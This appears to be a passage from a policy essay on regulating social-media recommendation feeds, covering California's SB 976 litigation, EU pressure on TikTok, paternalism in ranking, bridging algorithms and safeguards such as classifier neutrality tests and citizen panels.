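California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, tests the question in the footnote. The law defines an "addictive feed" as one that selects or orders users' posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. A platform may not give such a feed to someone it knows is a minor without verifiable parental consent. From January 2027, it must apply the restrictions to everyone it has not reasonably determined to be an adult. Platforms must also let parents limit their child's time on a personalised feed, with a default limit of one hour a day, and make an unpersonalised feed the default.

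There are exceptions for searches, private messages and creators whose posts the user has expressly requested. The grieving 15-year-old could still follow a bereavement charity or search for videos about grief. But without a parent's consent, the feed could not recommend more of those videos based on how long the teenager watched them.

Google, Meta and TikTok asked a federal court to block these provisions, and Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026. His *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) distinguishes content moderation from personalisation. A platform that bans hate speech expresses the judgement that hate speech is bad, but it can recommend cat videos to someone who has watched them before without having an opinion about cats. Davila called such a feed "merely a mirror" of the user's apparent interests.

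The companies pointed out that their engineers had chosen to maximise engagement. Davila did not think this choice conveyed a message. He also noted that the law does not require platforms to carry or remove any particular post.

The order is preliminary, and Davila wrote that further evidence could still show that the provisions are unconstitutional. The companies appealed. Later in August, Davila declined to suspend the law during the appeal because they had not shown that complying would cause irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). In September they asked the appeals court to suspend it (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). The state replied in October that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026).

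Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, gives several reasons to think the ruling is wrong. The Supreme Court's footnote was about feeds that respond *solely* to behaviour, while the companies' feeds also apply their content standards. Making protection depend on moral judgement is also odd, because a decision to exclude bad content would then count as speech but a decision to offer interesting content would not. Minors have free-speech rights too, and the law makes it harder for them to find lawful material they want.

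Calvert is right that the two kinds of decision are hard to separate. Davila's account fits a system that filters out forbidden posts and then ranks the rest. But when a platform includes quality scores in the ranking formula, one number combines the company's judgement with the user's habits.

SB 976 restricts only the part of a feed's ranking that depends on the user. A platform could still demote tabloid-style videos for every teenager, as long as it did not use each teenager's history to do so. That makes the law much easier to defend than one that required platforms to favour particular videos.

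In an earlier ruling in the dispute, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit said that the more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely the First Amendment is to protect it. A platform that adds quality scores or bridging to its feed therefore strengthens its claim to protection. This helps companies that want to reform their feeds, but it may also make the most carefully designed feeds the hardest to require by law.

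Calling a rule a "design" measure does not settle its legality either. SB 976 makes minors' accounts private by default, and the appeals court found that this passed intermediate scrutiny, the more lenient of the two main tests for laws that affect speech, according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law*. But the law also hid like counts from minors, and the judges thought that rule would probably fail. Like counts convey information, so the judges applied the stricter test, under which California would have had to try milder steps first, such as encouraging voluntary filters. Meta has since agreed to hide like counts from teenagers in its settlement with the states. Such settlements deserve close examination because officials can sometimes use them to obtain measures they probably could not impose by law.

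### The charge that Europe censors

Some members of the US Congress accuse the EU of using its platform rules to restrict American speech. A September 2025 hearing was titled *Europe's Threat to American Speech and Innovation* (House Judiciary Committee Republicans, 2025). In July 2026, lawmakers urged President Trump to open a trade investigation into the DSA and the EU's digital competition law (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

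The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, led the campaign. Jahangir and Jackson (2026), in *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe’s Digital Regulations?*, write that his hearings helped give political weight to conspiracy theories. They ask whether the campaign will continue now that House Republicans have chosen Jordan to lead them in the next Congress, where they will have fewer seats.

The concern holds even without a conspiracy. A company threatened with a large fine has a strong reason to demote any post it is unsure about, including lawful ones, because it rarely loses much by demoting too many. If it uses the same ranking system everywhere, those demotions will also affect what Americans see.

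European Commission officials answered in November that their case about TikTok's "For You" feed was not about removing content, and the changes they asked for did not require removal. But a post can lose most of its readers without being removed, and in *Moody* the US Supreme Court treated demotion as an expressive choice, like removal.

The Commission's answer is most convincing for its demand that TikTok stop using viewing time, because that demand would apply equally to videos about grief, football and tax. The answer is weaker for dispersion, because dispersion requires TikTok to identify subjects that people should see less often in a row. The answer also doesn't cover the whole DSA, which makes platforms deal with illegal content too.

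### Changing feeds for people's own good

Adults are free to read things that make them angry, and many would resent a company that tried to calm them down. In the ten-day experiment on X, a ranking changed participants' feelings about the other party, and most noticed no effect, but they had agreed to take part. Secretly doing the same to all of a platform's users would resemble the manipulation that Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering, with social harmony as the goal instead of engagement.

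Defenders of these interventions can reply that every ranking shapes its users. Machidon (2025) argues in *Beyond Algorethics* that recommenders shape people's choices as well as reflecting them. Even a newest-first feed favours people who post often. So a platform cannot avoid influencing users by leaving its feed alone, but that does not make every kind of influence acceptable. A friend can affect what you read by suggesting a book or by throwing away your letters, but you know about the suggestion and can ignore it.

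Machidon also cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea of "moral deskilling", which is that people who let algorithms choose for them may lose the ability to judge ideas for themselves. Machidon applies this to feeds that maximise engagement, but a feed that quietly removes every insult could have the same effect.

This reply does not fit easily with Davila's ruling, which treats a feed as a reflection of its user. Both descriptions can still be correct, because a feed can change its user's habits without telling the user anything, as a slot machine can with a gambler.

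Another defence of some changes is that users want them. Showing fewer of the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm favoured, for example, would follow readers' wishes. But the audit by Milli and colleagues suggests that following those wishes would do little to reduce attacks on the other side, and people reported a worse experience with two feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which added news or challenged stereotypes. Anyone who wants a platform to adopt those two feeds needs a different justification, such as a benefit to society, and should state it openly.

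*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), a study of chatbots, found that people often distinguish between what a system should do by default and what it should do on request. Feeds could adopt a similar compromise by demoting hostile posts by default and letting any adult switch this off. Most people would probably never open the setting, so the platform would still influence them, but they could opt out.

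Children are the clearest exception to the objection, because most people accept limits for a 10-year-old that they would reject for themselves. Machidon notes that the part of the brain responsible for impulse control is still developing in adolescents. SB 976 also leaves the choice to parents, so families who disagree with California can opt out. However, parents don't always know best. A gay teenager in a hostile home might be unwilling to ask for a personalised feed, and would then have to search for supportive videos.

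Parental consent can also remove too much protection. SB 976 does not limit repetition, so if the grieving teenager's parents agreed to a personalised feed, the same rabbit hole could form, for up to an hour a day by default.

Protecting children also burdens adults. To treat minors differently, a platform must estimate everyone's age, and NetChoice argued that having to prove their age would deter adults from using these services. A platform could apply a mild protection, such as a cap on runs of similar videos, to everyone and let adults turn it off, but it would still need to check the age of anyone who tried to turn it off.

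### Who chooses the values

To reduce hostility in a feed, someone has to define hostility. Companies already make such choices without a public mandate, and X's recommended feed moved some users' political views to the right. But these faults do not give anyone the authority to choose a replacement.

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, for example, Stray and colleagues define "prosocial" broadly, to include content that is informative or constructive, supports democracy, or bridges divides. A panel of academic judges ranked the competition entries by scientific interest and how feasible they were to test. The core research team made the final selection, and Google's Jigsaw helped fund the team's own two feeds, which used Jigsaw's classifiers. This process is a reasonable way to choose experiments, but not to decide what hundreds of millions of people will read. Because 62% of participants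 were Democrats or leaned that way, the average results also mainly reflect the reactions of one side.

Asking the public would not produce a ready-made answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wanted from a chatbot. Truthfulness was the most popular value, but only 49% of people asked for it, and most of the other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, others expert opinion, and others unpopular views. A feed that added stories from outlets rated by experts would suit people who wanted expert opinion better than those who wanted unpopular views.

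The figures overstate the disagreement, because people wrote only a few sentences each. Someone who did not mention truthfulness may still value it.

The greatest danger is that a government or an owner could use a tool built to reduce hostility to suppress dissent. Someone protesting against a ruling party that jails its opponents might express dislike of that party and refuse to cooperate with it, and the classifier in the ten-day experiment looked for both attitudes. Stray and colleagues write that disagreement and conflict are basic to democracy and not necessarily harmful, and that the problem is hostility between hardened groups. But a ranking system has to turn that distinction into a score, and whoever controls the scoring can change which posts count as hostile.

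Rewarding agreement creates a different risk, which is that it can disadvantage correct but unpopular views. Bridging protects a political minority better than a simple vote does, but it accounts only for the divisions the system has learned, which on X are mostly political.

Suppose a feed has 50 left-wing and 50 right-wing readers, with two wheelchair users on each side. A post complains that the local station has no lift. All four wheelchair users approve of it, along with a fifth of everyone else. Its approval is about 24% on each side, so it ranks far below a pleasant concert post that 70% of each side likes. The two political sides agree, and the people who know most about the station barely affect the result.

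Mistakes of this kind matter less in Community Notes, where readers still see the original post if a correct note fails to win approval from both sides. In a bridged feed, they may not see a correct post at all if it fails the same test. This is a good reason to make agreement only one part of the ranking score and to keep a feed where people see everything from the accounts they follow.

### Safeguards and their limits

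A platform can test whether its hostility classifier is neutral between viewpoints. It could take 1,000 hostile posts about Republicans, change each one to attack Democrats, and run the classifier on both versions. If the classifier demotes 600 of the originals but only 450 of the altered posts, it is biased. Even a classifier that passes will demote more posts from whichever side writes more hostile ones.

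A neutral rule may also ignore differences that matter. A limit on consecutive videos about suicide would treat a helpline's video the same as one that encourages suicide. The platform may want to treat them differently, and under *Moody* a state probably cannot stop it from doing so.

Publishing the objective lets outsiders see what a feed rewards and notice when the owner changes it. X's releases have shown that code alone reveals too little, so a platform should also publish the results of neutrality tests and its reasons for each major change. But publication will also help people who want to game the feed.

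Citizen panels could decide trade-offs that experts have no special right to settle. For example, a panel of randomly chosen users could hear the evidence on adding news to feeds and decide whether less polarisation is worth a worse experience. Such panels might still leave out small groups. If a group makes up 1% of users, a random panel of 150 people has a 22% chance of including none of its members. Panels may also represent only one country. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that the one attempt they found to involve the public in writing principles for a chatbot included only US citizens.

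If users can choose between competing rankers, as they can on Bluesky, no single group has to choose the values for everyone. But someone still has to pick the default. Competition also cannot protect people who are harmed by what others read.

The remaining safeguard is to regulate how a feed works, not which subjects or opinions appear in it. This largely avoids the dispute over values, but it doesn't help with problems that depend on what posts say, such as a flood of threats.

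### Which measures are most exposed

| Measure | Free speech, if a US law requires it | Paternalism | Choice of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demoting hostility or rewarding agreement | Very exposed, because the aim is a different mix of speech | Very exposed, unless users can switch it off | Very exposed, because someone must define hostility |
| Limiting runs of listed subjects | Exposed, because the law names subjects | Less exposed for children than for adults | Somewhat exposed, because someone writes the list |
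| Not using minors' viewing time | Unsettled while the California case is on appeal | Slightly exposed | Slightly exposed, since no opinion gains |
| Discounting likes from fake accounts | Probably less exposed, because the rule is about accounts, not views | Barely exposed | Slightly exposed, because real groups can look fake |
| Letting users choose a ranker | Less exposed, since the platform keeps its own feed | Barely exposed | Slightly exposed, because someone picks the default |

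The free-speech objection applies to governments. If a platform chooses to demote hostile posts, the First Amendment protects that choice, though users can still object that it is paternalistic or that nobody asked them.

Outside audits don't change anyone's feed, but they may not avoid all these objections. SB 976 also required platforms to disclose each year how many minors used them and how many had parental consent. Davila blocked that requirement in an earlier ruling, and California did not appeal. An American law requiring platforms to publish how often teenagers see 20 similar videos in a row could face the same challenge.
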